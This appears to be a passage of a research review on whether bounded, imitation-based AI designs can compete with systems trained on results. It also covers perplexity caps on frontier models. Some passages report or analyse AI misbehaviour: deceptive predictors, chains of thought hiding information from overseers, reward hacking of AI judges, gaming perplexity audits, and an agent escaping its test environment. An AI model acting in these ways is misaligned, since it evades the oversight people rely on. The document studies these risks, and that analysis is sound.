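$$\frac{P(\text{AI} \mid \text{plan})}{P(\text{person} \mid \text{plan})} = \frac{P(\text{AI})}{P(\text{person})} \times \frac{P(\text{plan} \mid \text{AI})}{P(\text{plan} \mid \text{person})}$$

If the model expects a very capable AI to have written 1 in 1,000 delivery plans, this might give:

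| What the firm asks for | Chance a person's plan is this good | Chance an AI's plan is this good | Chance an AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good plan | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.1% |
| A plan better than any dispatcher has ever made | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 99% |

In the second case the planner mostly predicts what an AI would write, and that AI might have aims of its own. The firm can avoid this by asking only for plans that a good dispatcher could plausibly have made, but this gets harder as AI systems write more of the world's documents. If the model assigns a 50% probability to any given plan having been written by a very capable AI, even a request for a dispatcher-level plan has a 50% chance of producing a prediction of what such an AI would write.

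This safeguard depends on the user's restraint, because the model could still answer the riskier request. It also depends on the model being only a predictor. If training has produced a deceptive agent that acts like a predictor, careful requests may not help.

### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, offer a safeguard with a mathematical guarantee. Their imitator learns while it works and can always hand a decision back to the person it copies. It keeps many candidate models of that person, each with a weight that rises when the candidate predicts the person's choices well. At each step it takes seriously only the candidates with enough weight, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it:

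$$\pi_{\text{imitator}}(a) = \min_{\text{serious candidates } \pi'} \pi'(a), \qquad \theta = 1 - \sum_a \pi_{\text{imitator}}(a)$$

The probability left over, $\theta$, is the chance that it asks for help. With three serious candidates for the dispatcher, one decision might look like this:

| Next stop | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
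| Far end of the zone | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| School | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Ask the dispatcher | | | | 0.20 |

The planner never goes to the school on its own, because two of the candidates say that she wouldn't.

The main theorem says that if a bad event would be extremely unlikely with the person making every decision, it stays unlikely with the imitator in charge. Let $p$ be the event's probability over $t$ steps if the person acts throughout, $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of possible actions, $w$ the weight that the imitator gives at the start to the correct model of the person, and $\alpha$ a setting that is smaller when the imitator takes more candidates seriously. Then

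$$P_{\text{imitator}}(\text{bad event and } E) \le \frac{t^2 s}{\left(\log \dfrac{t^2 s}{27p} - 3 \log\log\left(1 + \dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3}, \qquad s = \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

Here $E$ is the event that the correct model always stays among the serious candidates, which has probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. The limit approaches zero as $p$ does, but very slowly. Even for a single decision between two actions, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $w$ close to 1, the limit is below 100% only if $p$ is less than about one in two billion billion. The theorem shows that such a guarantee is possible, but an engineer could not use these numbers to certify a delivery planner.

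The guarantee also requires strong assumptions. One of the candidates must describe the person exactly, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic. The designers have to set $\alpha$ well below $w$, although they don't know $w$. And the world must react the same way whether the person or the imitator chose the action, so the guarantee would not hold if customers treated the planner differently from the dispatcher.

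The price is the person's time. A second theorem limits the expected total of the cubed chances of asking:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \theta_t^3\right] \le s$$

Requests must therefore become rarer, but they may never stop. If the chance of asking at step $t$ were $1/\sqrt{t}$, the sum of the cubes of these chances would stay below 3. The dispatcher would still get about 2,000 requests in the first million decisions, and she would have to remain available because more would follow.

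The imitator may need much less help than the formula allows. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent choosing restaurants for three clients, who would quit if the imitator's recommendations stopped looking like hers. With about half a million candidate models, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, roughly 12,000 of which required a recommendation. No client quit in any of the 20 runs. But the candidates included the correct model, and real people are much harder to describe than this travel agent. The later paper on penalties suggests using such an imitator to keep outcome-based training in check, but Cohen and colleagues couldn't test the idea because an exact version would take too much computing.

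### What remains of each design's bound

In a CoEm, the bound on each step can hold if ordinary code does the work or tightly restricts what a model can output. The bound on each model fails when engineers build a part from a general language model. The bound on the whole system, which Conjecture wanted, holds only if the operator also limits copies and speed. Conjecture's rules against autonomous agents and swarms would help, but they govern how people use a CoEm, so a customer who broke them could run a thousand human-like dispatchers overnight.

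The only limit left on an approval-directed agent is the one on each step. That limit rises whenever the overseer gets better assistants, and it doesn't hold where the agent can exploit the overseer's mistakes.

Imitative amplification puts the firmest limit on what the model can do in a single step, because a person with help wrote each training example. If the dispatcher is the only demonstrator, the planner can't combine many people's knowledge, though it may still be more consistent than she is. This holds only if the developers start with a model that hasn't already learned from other people or from results. Even then, the limit applies only to a single step, because the design is meant to let the finished model and the whole system exceed what one person can do.

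## How much capability is lost without training on results?

All three designs avoid training a whole system on its results, so they lose whatever capability that training would have added. The best evidence of how much they lose comes from experiments that compare similar models with and without such training, first in Go and later in mathematics.

### Go with and without human games

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) compared two networks of the same design. One learned from games between amateurs, while the other, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself.

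AlphaGo Zero learns in a loop. In each position a search runs 1,600 simulations, guided by the network, and usually finds a much stronger move than the network would have picked alone. When the game ends, the rules decide who won. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a) \log p(a)$$

plus a small term that keeps the network's weights from growing. Here $p(a)$ is the probability that the network gives to move $a$, and $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the search gives to it. The network's forecast of the result is $v$, and the real result $z$ is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

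The second part of the formula is the imitation objective, with the search in place of the driver. The loop therefore looks a lot like imitative amplification. The search makes the network more capable, and the network then learns to do in one step what took the search 1,600 simulations. The big difference is $z$, the result of each game, which corrects the network's estimates of how good positions are. The next search relies on those estimates. Yudkowsky pointed out that amplification lacks this correction.

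The network trained on human games predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero but was the weaker player. It got 54.3% of their moves right, against 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero after three days of training. AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours. After three days, AlphaGo Zero also won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, although that version had trained for months. The human-trained network even had some advantages over a pure imitator, since it also learned to predict who would win and used search when it played.

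Starting from human games did little harm. AlphaGo Master, another of DeepMind's programs, began with human games and then learned from self-play. It won all 60 of its online games against top professionals and, according to DeepMind (2017), beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master by 89 games to 11, but Master was already well above any human player. The imitator seems to have been weak mostly because it had too few results to learn from.

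AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer variations that nobody had known. It was slow to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early. A strict human-level bound on each move would have ruled out some of the moves that made it strong.

Go is close to the ideal case for training on results. Each game has a clear winner, and AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. A delivery van that drove one route a day would need more than 13,000 years to produce as many results. A delivery firm can simulate routes instead, but then its route planner learns only about what the simulator includes.

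### Learning mathematics from the answer key

The best-known figures for language models come from *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek started with a base model, which had only learned to predict text, in this case from web pages and e-books. Such a model roughly imitates everyone who writes, although some of the web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek then rewarded the model for correct answers and proper formatting, without giving it any worked solutions to copy.

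With one attempt per problem, the resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American high-school students. When it took the most common of 16 answers, it reached 86.7%. Either way, it scored well above the average human competitor.

DeepSeek's training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million attempted solutions. A mathematician who spent 20 minutes on each would need almost 900 working years to write that many. Training by imitation might need far fewer examples, but people have to write all of them, whereas DeepSeek needed only the answers to the questions.

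DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without human demonstrations because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried. It also observes that people's written solutions often omit the checking and rethinking that went into them. R1-Zero learned to write at length, review its work and try other approaches without being shown how.

The reasoning of DeepSeek's R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek started the next version with thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. That version followed instructions much better but scored only 59.0% on the AIME, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. More reinforcement learning brought the score back up to 74.0%, and the final R1 reached 79.8%. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for keeping to one language, which made its reasoning easier to read but slightly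 lowered its performance. That small loss is encouraging for people who want readable reasoning, but DeepSeek recovered most of the earlier drop on the AIME by training on results again.

The rise from 15.6% to 77.9% overstates what the three designs would lose, because the base model had been trained only to continue text, not to solve competition problems. DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, which started from the same base and received both demonstrations and some reinforcement learning, scored 39.2%. A fairer test would train the base model on a very large number of good human solutions and then compare it with R1-Zero.

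### Copying a model that learned from results

Imitation does very well when the model has the right thing to copy. DeepSeek took a smaller base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and trained one version with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. It trained another by distillation, using 800,000 examples that it had generated with R1:

| How the smaller model learned | AIME 2024 | Graduate-level science | Programming |
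|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on results | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Copying R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) reports that distillation generally takes less compute than reinforcement learning for small models, and works better. A weak model that learns from results has to find a correct answer before it can learn from it, while distillation always gives it a good answer to copy.

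This doesn't show that imitating humans is enough, because R1 got much of its skill from training on results. Suppose the delivery firm trained a planner to copy a network that had learned from tour lengths. The planner wouldn't train on driving times itself, but it would copy the choices that short tours had reinforced, along with any odd habits such as always going clockwise. Copying wouldn't limit it to human level, since the network it copies isn't human. DeepSeek concludes that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

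Imitative amplification needs a fast model to absorb the skill of a much slower and more capable system, and R1's small copies show that this can work. It is still uncertain whether a person with AI helpers can be as good a demonstrator as R1.

### Fifty solutions written by people

In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B on reasoning written by people. Volunteers who had once competed in mathematics, and were now students, professors and engineers, solved 50 competition problems and wrote down their thinking in great detail. The researchers then tested the trained model on 256 other problems, with 64 attempts at each.

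The first version did badly, so the team revised the solutions three times. They added headings that marked wrong turns and fresh starts, then a section that tried simple cases first. For the last version, they put the steps in the order someone might discover them, because people usually write up a solution after they have found it.

| What the model trained on | Right on one attempt | Right by vote of 64 |
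|---|---|---|
| 50 human solutions, in four versions | 3.9% to 5.5% | 10.9% to 15.2% |
| The last version, edited by a language model | 7.8% to 10.0% | 15.6% to 18.0% |
| Thousands of solutions from an ordinary chat model | 11.1% to 12.4% | 14.5% to 15.8% |
| 50 solutions from QwQ, a reasoning model | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| 50 solutions from QwQ with wrong final answers | 21.2% | 33.6% |

The revisions made no clear difference. The model did no better with human solutions than the 5.4% it scored when it simply read 20 of QwQ's solutions before answering. The human solutions were nearly as long as QwQ's, so length doesn't explain this.

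If wrong solutions work as well as right ones, as the last row suggests, the 50 examples can't be teaching the model much mathematics. They seem to prompt it to use abilities it already has, by showing it a way of working. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what a model could learn from a million human solutions.

Du and colleagues think the volunteers' different styles were part of the problem, since a model's solutions are more uniform. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly argues that human solutions can be terse or unlike the way a model reasons, so the model copies their surface features. QwQ's solutions may also have been easier to copy because QwQ comes from the same family as the model that learned from them. Du and colleagues are still optimistic that carefully edited human reasoning could work, and they released all four versions for others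 to try.

Still, the result raises a difficulty for designs that depend on human reasoning. A dispatcher's log shows that she sent the van to the bakery, but not the two plans she considered and rejected. Cognitive emulation needs someone to write down the missing reasoning. These volunteers were unusually good at mathematics, but in four attempts they didn't write theirs down in a form the model could use. Imitative amplification may have less difficulty, because it records the dispatcher's sub-questions as she asks them.

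### What 256 attempts can reveal

Outcome-based training may add less ability than these scores suggest. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time can already solve it, in a sense, and training might only make it do so reliably.

Researchers test this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, then for that problem

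$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model can solve 80 out of 100 problems, each of them 5% of the time. After outcome-based training it solves 60 of them 90% of the time, and never solves the other 40:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After training on results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 54% |
| 16 | 45% | 60% |
| 256 | 80% | 60% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts increased. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. During one training run,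 accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, so it could plausibly have written them itself.

Lucky guesses can inflate this measure. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get about 23% right within 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read some of the solutions. Among the hardest solved problems in a set of school-level questions, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25, and the trained model for 23 out of 25. Programming results are even better evidence, because code that passes every test is rarely a lucky guess.

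The finding matters because the base models needed only hundreds of attempts. With enough attempts, even random typing would produce a correct proof, and AlphaGo Zero's first random moves could in principle have won a game against a champion. But the random Go player would have needed impossibly many attempts, so training clearly created a new ability in that case.

If Yue and colleagues are right, large-scale imitation already supplies many of the ideas, and a design that avoids outcome-based training could try to recover them by selecting the good attempts. An approval-directed agent is well suited to this because its overseer already rates proposals. Lightman and colleagues' step judge selected solutions in a similar way. But the system has to generate hundreds of attempts instead of one, and somebody has to recognise the right answer. Voting often won't find an answer that appears in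 only 5% of attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a vote among 64 attempts raised the AIME score of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length, only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

Other researchers dispute the finding itself. *ProRL* (2025) argued that reinforcement learning does let models solve new problems if it runs long enough under careful control. Some later studies that check the reasoning as well as the answer also defend reinforcement learning.

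*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang et al., 2026) explains why ordinary training might get stuck. DeepSeek's method scores each attempt at a problem relative to the others in its group. When every attempt fails, as happens on the hardest problems, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

To fix this, they found problems at the edge of a model's ability and gave it a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them before more reinforcement learning. They did this three times with each of five models. The average share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. So training on results can be part of a method that widens the range of problems a model can solve, but here some of the new ideas came from the teacher's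 solutions.

This dispute matters less for competitiveness than it may seem, because even if outcome-based training adds only reliability, a rival that has it will be worth more to most customers. The firm's dispatcher, for example, wants one good answer. If she asks whether to accept a new contract and gets 256 different replies, one excellent reply among them doesn't help her much.

### Is human data a ceiling?

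David Silver, the first author of the AlphaGo Zero paper, and Rich Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, take the strongest view of what AI misses by only imitating people. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that AI agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from their own experience. They accept that imitation can reproduce many human skills competently, but doubt that imitation alone can go further. Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, quotes their claim that human data has nearly run out of new knowledge to offer in mathematics, coding and science.

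The chess networks outplayed the weak players they copied. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons about reinforcement learning, therefore goes too far in stating an even firmer limit: a model that imitates a demonstrator can at best match the demonstrator.

By late 2026, systems trained partly on results had solved famous open problems in mathematics, as Silver and Sutton's view would lead us to expect. This is strong evidence that systems without such training would be much less capable at the hardest mathematics. We can't tell how much less, because the systems that solved these problems also learned from an enormous amount of human writing. If Yue and colleagues' finding applied to them, their base models could already have produced these proofs, but perhaps only once in a very large number of attempts. Mathematics also suits training on results unusually well, because a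 computer can check a formal proof.

Steven Byrnes argues that imitation also can't teach a model to keep learning. Suppose the dispatcher moves to a new town and learns its streets over a year. To predict what she would do on day 300, a model that no longer changes would have to work out what the previous 299 days had taught her. It would in effect have to run her learning process, and its predictions would then come from that process rather than from imitation. Byrnes doesn't think a longer record of her days would fix this, because what she knows by then may be far outside anything the model can represent.

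One reader thought small changes to current methods would be enough, such as occasionally fine-tuning a model on its own reasoning. Byrnes thinks this might or might not work, but that the learning would then come from the training program around the model. This argument is separate from the one about results, since a model trained on results also stops learning when its training stops. Imitative amplification partly addresses it, because the dispatcher keeps giving demonstrations, which pass on what she learns to the planner. But the planner then learns about the new town only as fast as she does, while a rival could learn from every trip of every van.

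### The newest comparisons

Experiments from the second half of 2026 mostly favour training on results, though none tests human imitation at the scale of a leading model. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) compared imitation with training on results for abductive reasoning (finding the best explanation for some facts). Two versions of each model trained on the same tasks in the same format, one by copying written reasoning and the other by receiving rewards for correct answers. The rewarded version did better on every new task for one model and on 9 of 11 for another. But the copied reasoning was machine-written, so a better demonstrator might have narrowed the gap.

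*Pixel is All You Need* (November 2026) studied very small models that work through problems as a series of image frames. With 130 million parameters, the model that learned from its own attempts beat the model trained on optimal examples on all six tasks. Its lead ranged from 84.6% against 39.0% on word problems to 43.7% against 35.7% on a task that involved tracing and adding. On one task, it had learned to take smaller steps than the examples showed, over more frames, which made each frame less likely to contain an error. With 33 million parameters, it won on only four tasks.

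In robotics, the loss can be small. *$R^3$* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train robots to reason in words and compared them with robots that imitated demonstrations. The methods performed about equally well on tasks the robots had already seen earlier in training, with one exception. Reasoning helped more when the robots had to adapt to something less familiar.

### Where little is lost

DeepSeek's own tests show how much the gap depends on the task. They compare the base model with R1-Zero, which differs from it only by training on correct answers and format:

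| Task | Base model | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 15.6% | 77.9% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 20.1% | 30.3% |
| Harder exam questions in many subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 64.4% | 68.9% |
| Easier exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 87.1% | 88.8% |
| Questions about a passage of text (DROP) | 89.0% | 89.1% |
| Following precise instructions (IF-Eval) | 58.6% | 46.6% |

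Scores on reading comprehension and ordinary exam questions barely improved, and scores on following instructions got worse. These tasks depend mostly on what the model has already read or on doing what a person asked, and long chains of trial and error help little with either. The base model also scored high on the easier tests already, which left less room for improvement.

This favors cognitive emulation, because the routine office work that Conjecture hoped to sell consists largely of reading, sorting and following instructions. At the delivery firm, a system without outcome-based training could probably turn a customer's note into a time slot almost as well as one with it. The gap may be larger for route planning, though on the one Amazon route that Mesa and colleagues examined, the driver was less than 3% slower than the solver. Imitative amplification faces the largest gap, because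 its supporters want it for problems at least as hard as competition mathematics. The extra help from the tree of copies would have to make up the difference.

Writing is different because it has no answer key to train on. DeepSeek found it hard to build a reliable reward for such tasks, so it relied on human examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. A developer who avoids outcome-based training gives up little here, since rivals can't use much of it either. Training on approval may even work better for writing. R1's score on AlpacaEval rose from 62.1% to 87.6% in the last stage of training, which added rewards from a learned judge of helpfulness. But AlpacaEval also uses a language model to judge which answers are better, so some of the gain may come from learning to score well with such judges. DeepSeek used the helpfulness rewards only for the final 400 steps, to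 limit reward hacking.

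## Is a less capable but bounded AI still worth building?

A system that is worse than its rivals at the hardest mathematics may still be good enough to sell. It may also help with safety research before the rivals become dangerous. And it wouldn't need to outperform them if governments or AI companies agreed to restrict them.

### What does an odd mistake cost?

A system that reliably matched a capable person at each step could do much of the work that employers now pay people to do. Conjecture based its sales case on this. But the customer's alternative is often a stronger AI system, not a person, and the choice then depends on how much damage the stronger system's mistakes would do.

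Suppose the delivery firm runs ten vans, and a planner trained on results saves five minutes on each. If a driver costs $30 an hour, that is worth $25 a day. Suppose this planner also misses one slot in 1,000 that a CoEm would have met. With 200 stops a day, the two planners are equally good value when

$$\text{cost of a missed slot} = \frac{\$25}{200 \times 0.001} = \$125$$

A late parcel of socks costs a firm much less than the break-even cost, so the firm would buy the stronger planner. A late delivery of insulin could cost far more, so a firm that delivers insulin might buy the CoEm. But if the stronger planner improves until it misses only one slot in 10,000, the break-even cost rises to $1,250, and the CoEm loses some of those customers too.

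Buyers have often put results first. UPS uses its route-planning software, ORION, even though drivers hate some of its instructions. In mid-2025, Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed companies that build on language models and found that they tended to move to the best new model instead of saving money on an older one.

Price-conscious buyers don't necessarily help bounded designs. DeepSeek's small copies of R1 are cheap to run, but they learned from a model that was rewarded for correct results. A firm that wants predictability can also put ordinary code around a strong model, such as a scheduling check that rejects any output that isn't a valid time slot. This gives the firm some of the predictability of a cognitive emulation (CoEm) without limiting what the model can do.

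Bounded systems could find customers where one mistake is very expensive, or where someone must explain every decision to a regulator. This demand could justify building them, but it wouldn't give other developers a reason to stop building stronger systems. A reader of Conjecture's proposal complained that more human-like minds would add brainpower to the same economy and leave the AI race unchanged.

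### One researcher or a million

Conjecture's larger hope, beyond office work, was that bounded systems would greatly speed up alignment research, so that people would know how to control stronger AI before anyone deployed it.

A critic commenting on the proposal argued that running one emulated person at normal speed is roughly the same as hiring someone. But running a thousand of them at a thousand times normal speed, the critic said, creates a completely different AI system with its own internal pressures, and somebody has to align that whole system. The critic added that if one human-level mind at normal speed could solve the hardest part of alignment, a person could already do it.

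The amount of checking shows how different the two cases are. Suppose the copies work day and night, a person works 2,000 hours a year, and reviewing a piece of work takes a tenth as long as doing it:

| What runs for a year | Working years of research | Full-time reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| One copy at normal speed | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| 100 copies at normal speed | 438 | 44 |
| 1,000 copies at 1,000 times normal speed | 4.4 million | 438,000 |

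The critic's dilemma leaves out the middle row. A laboratory could find 44 reviewers, and 438 working years of competent research would be a large addition to a small field. How much that research would achieve depends on whether alignment work can be divided well among many workers, which the experiments on splitting problems haven't settled. A laboratory can also use a retargetable system to make AI more powerful, so it would have to choose to spend those years on safety.

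Even 100 well-behaved copies might form a system that behaves badly. Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture raised a similar worry with Christiano in December 2022, arguing that a well-aligned network could be combined with tools and other networks into a larger system that nobody had aligned. Christiano agreed that a network with as little as a pencil and paper can think in ways that the network alone can't. In principle, such a system could set out to disempower people without any part of the network representing that plan. The worry also applies to Conjecture's own plan, which was to combine many understandable parts.

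Another reader doubted that a CoEm would be ready in time. The reader thought that the level at which AI becomes very helpful for alignment research is probably close to the level at which it becomes very dangerous, and that a CoEm was unlikely to reach the helpful level before mainstream systems did. Researchers could then use the mainstream system straight away or wait for the CoEm, but by the time the CoEm was ready, mainstream systems would probably be very dangerous.

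Events have mostly supported this objection. Conjecture's project ended in March 2026 without a public demonstration of a CoEm, and later that year systems trained partly on results were solving famous open problems. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026) think today's base models may already be good enough for further training alone to turn them into superhuman AI researchers.

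A delay would give bounded assistants more time. In the same conversation with Alfour, Christiano guessed that companies would slow down by three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and by one to two years in a typical bad case. The delays so far have been shorter. In late November 2026, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by six weeks, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). In six weeks, 100 copies of a bounded assistant running at normal speed would do about 50 working years of research.

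Bounded systems might instead check the work of stronger ones. But a weaker checker may approve a bad plan because it doesn't know what the stronger system knows, as when the dispatcher approves a visit to a customer who the planner knows will be out. The design Christiano described to Alfour is meant to prevent this by having the planner and its supervisor share one network and see the same data. A separate, human-level checker would not share the planner's knowledge in this way.

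### Christiano's case for readable steps

*Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Christiano, 2023) defends a less strict design, the language model agent, which is a program that calls a model many times. Each call does a task that a person can understand and passes on the result in a form a person can read.

A developer can improve an agent that works in steps by using a bigger model or by arranging the steps better. Christiano argued that, for the same overall ability, relying more on the steps is safer because a smaller model is less likely to be deceptive and easier to oversee, and its developer has less to gain by training on outcomes. If a delivery firm could get equally good routes from one huge network or from a modest one that groups the stops, orders each group and checks the times, Christiano would choose the modest one.

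He didn't expect readable steps to be competitive by themselves. He planned to let the agent work through a problem in steps, then distil the result back into the model. He thought that distilling by imitation alone would probably lose too much performance. He preferred process-based training, which he thought carried about the same risk. He guessed that it might cut the chance of a fatal loss of competitiveness by 30%. If that wasn't enough, developers would need new techniques or a cautious use of outcomes.

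A critic in the comments predicted that companies would instead train agents end to end in complicated environments, because this was the fastest way to make them work. The results would be hard to audit. Christiano guessed that end-to-end training would make "at most marginal differences" to how well agents worked.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how companies shifted from scaling up pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, to using large amounts of reinforcement learning. This shift produced OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5, which were much better at reasoning and acting as agents. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training done after pretraining and from the move to reasoning models.

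Christiano was more accurate when he offered to bet that the gap between a model's immediate answers and its answers after written reasoning would widen. The gap did widen with reasoning models. But he had expected models to learn to reason this way by copying how people think, whereas companies developed much of this ability by rewarding results.

That difference affects how much people can trust the model's reasoning steps. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* argues that once training rewards a chain of thought for the answer it leads to, the chain may stop representing the model's real reasoning. Even if developers require every line to look logical, the model may learn to hide useful side information in logical-looking lines. Its author had earlier argued that language models might be a safe path to human-level AI, but now says that human level is no longer special under reinforcement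 learning, because the model is solving problems instead of imitating people.

Readers of Christiano's post disagreed about how bad this would get. One pointed out that current networks are poor at reasoning through several steps without writing them down, so writing still helps them. The critic replied that networks can also learn to write in code, and that DeepSeek's chains of thought already contained strange passages.

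None of this refutes Christiano's claim about safety, which compared agents of equal ability. But it counts against his hope that readable agents could keep up without much training on outcomes. Developers who can't afford to train their own large model have the most reason to build readable agents. One of Christiano's readers expected such developers to get passable results from an elaborate arrangement of steps before anyone trained a model for the same task.

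### A speed limit on prediction

In November 2026, the leaders of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits for their strongest systems. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should track how well their base models predict text and use that measure to set common limits. Eight days later, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

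OpenAI has proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI can get. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI gave no number for the first limit and named nobody to enforce it. OpenAI argued that shared rules are needed because careful companies fall behind. It had paused work on its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its test environment, and it said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

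The suggested yardstick is perplexity. If a text consists of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, and the model gives each one a probability $p$ based on the tokens before it, then

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one half would score 0.69, using natural logarithms. Researchers also call this measure pretraining loss.

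OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A cap would restrain something that is now changing fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He also expects today's methods of auditing models to get worse, and suggests that companies might have to develop a successor to reading chains of thought before they pass the first limit. This is another bad sign for designs that depend on readable steps.

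Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's own curve, but pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. Faisal reports the figures he used, which combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

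| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A cap set at a loss of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound. He also concludes that a cap could push companies towards smaller base models with heavier and possibly less safe training afterwards.

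The formula shows why this is bad for bounded designs. Apart from the minus sign and the averaging, it is the route planner's imitation objective, with the writer's next token in place of the driver's next stop. A cap on prediction therefore limits how well a company may train a general model to imitate. A company that reaches the cap can still improve its system by rewarding results, and its competitors will be doing so. Imitative amplification would suffer most, because it needs a model that copies people very well. A CoEm built from small models might stay well under the cap, but it would still face rivals trained on results.

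The cap also applies to only one model at one stage of training, so it doesn't limit the finished system or how many copies a company runs.

This criticism is strongest against a limit on prediction alone, which Pachocki didn't propose. He wrote of perplexity "and other measurements", and acknowledged that perplexity misses progress made after pretraining. He also thinks that better prediction is the main source of surprising new abilities, and that other methods mostly make use of them. Yue and colleagues found that base models can already produce many of the solutions given by versions trained with reinforcement learning, which fits this view. If he is right, capping prediction would eventually restrict what reinforcement learning can achieve, though the jump from 127 to 149 shows that this point could be a long way off.

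Larsen and colleagues would adopt the cap anyway, because it would gain some time and later rules could fill the gaps. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, then catch up rapidly if the limit lapsed. Companies could also cheat. Larsen and colleagues point out that a capable model would have infinite perplexity if it never produced the letter Z. Subtler tricks would be harder for an auditor to spot. Even honest scores are hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026) writes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token.

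### Other places to draw the line

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that planned laws in the United States, Europe, Britain and China relied too heavily on the scale of pretraining. Two earlier proposals for keeping AI within human control base their limits on something else.

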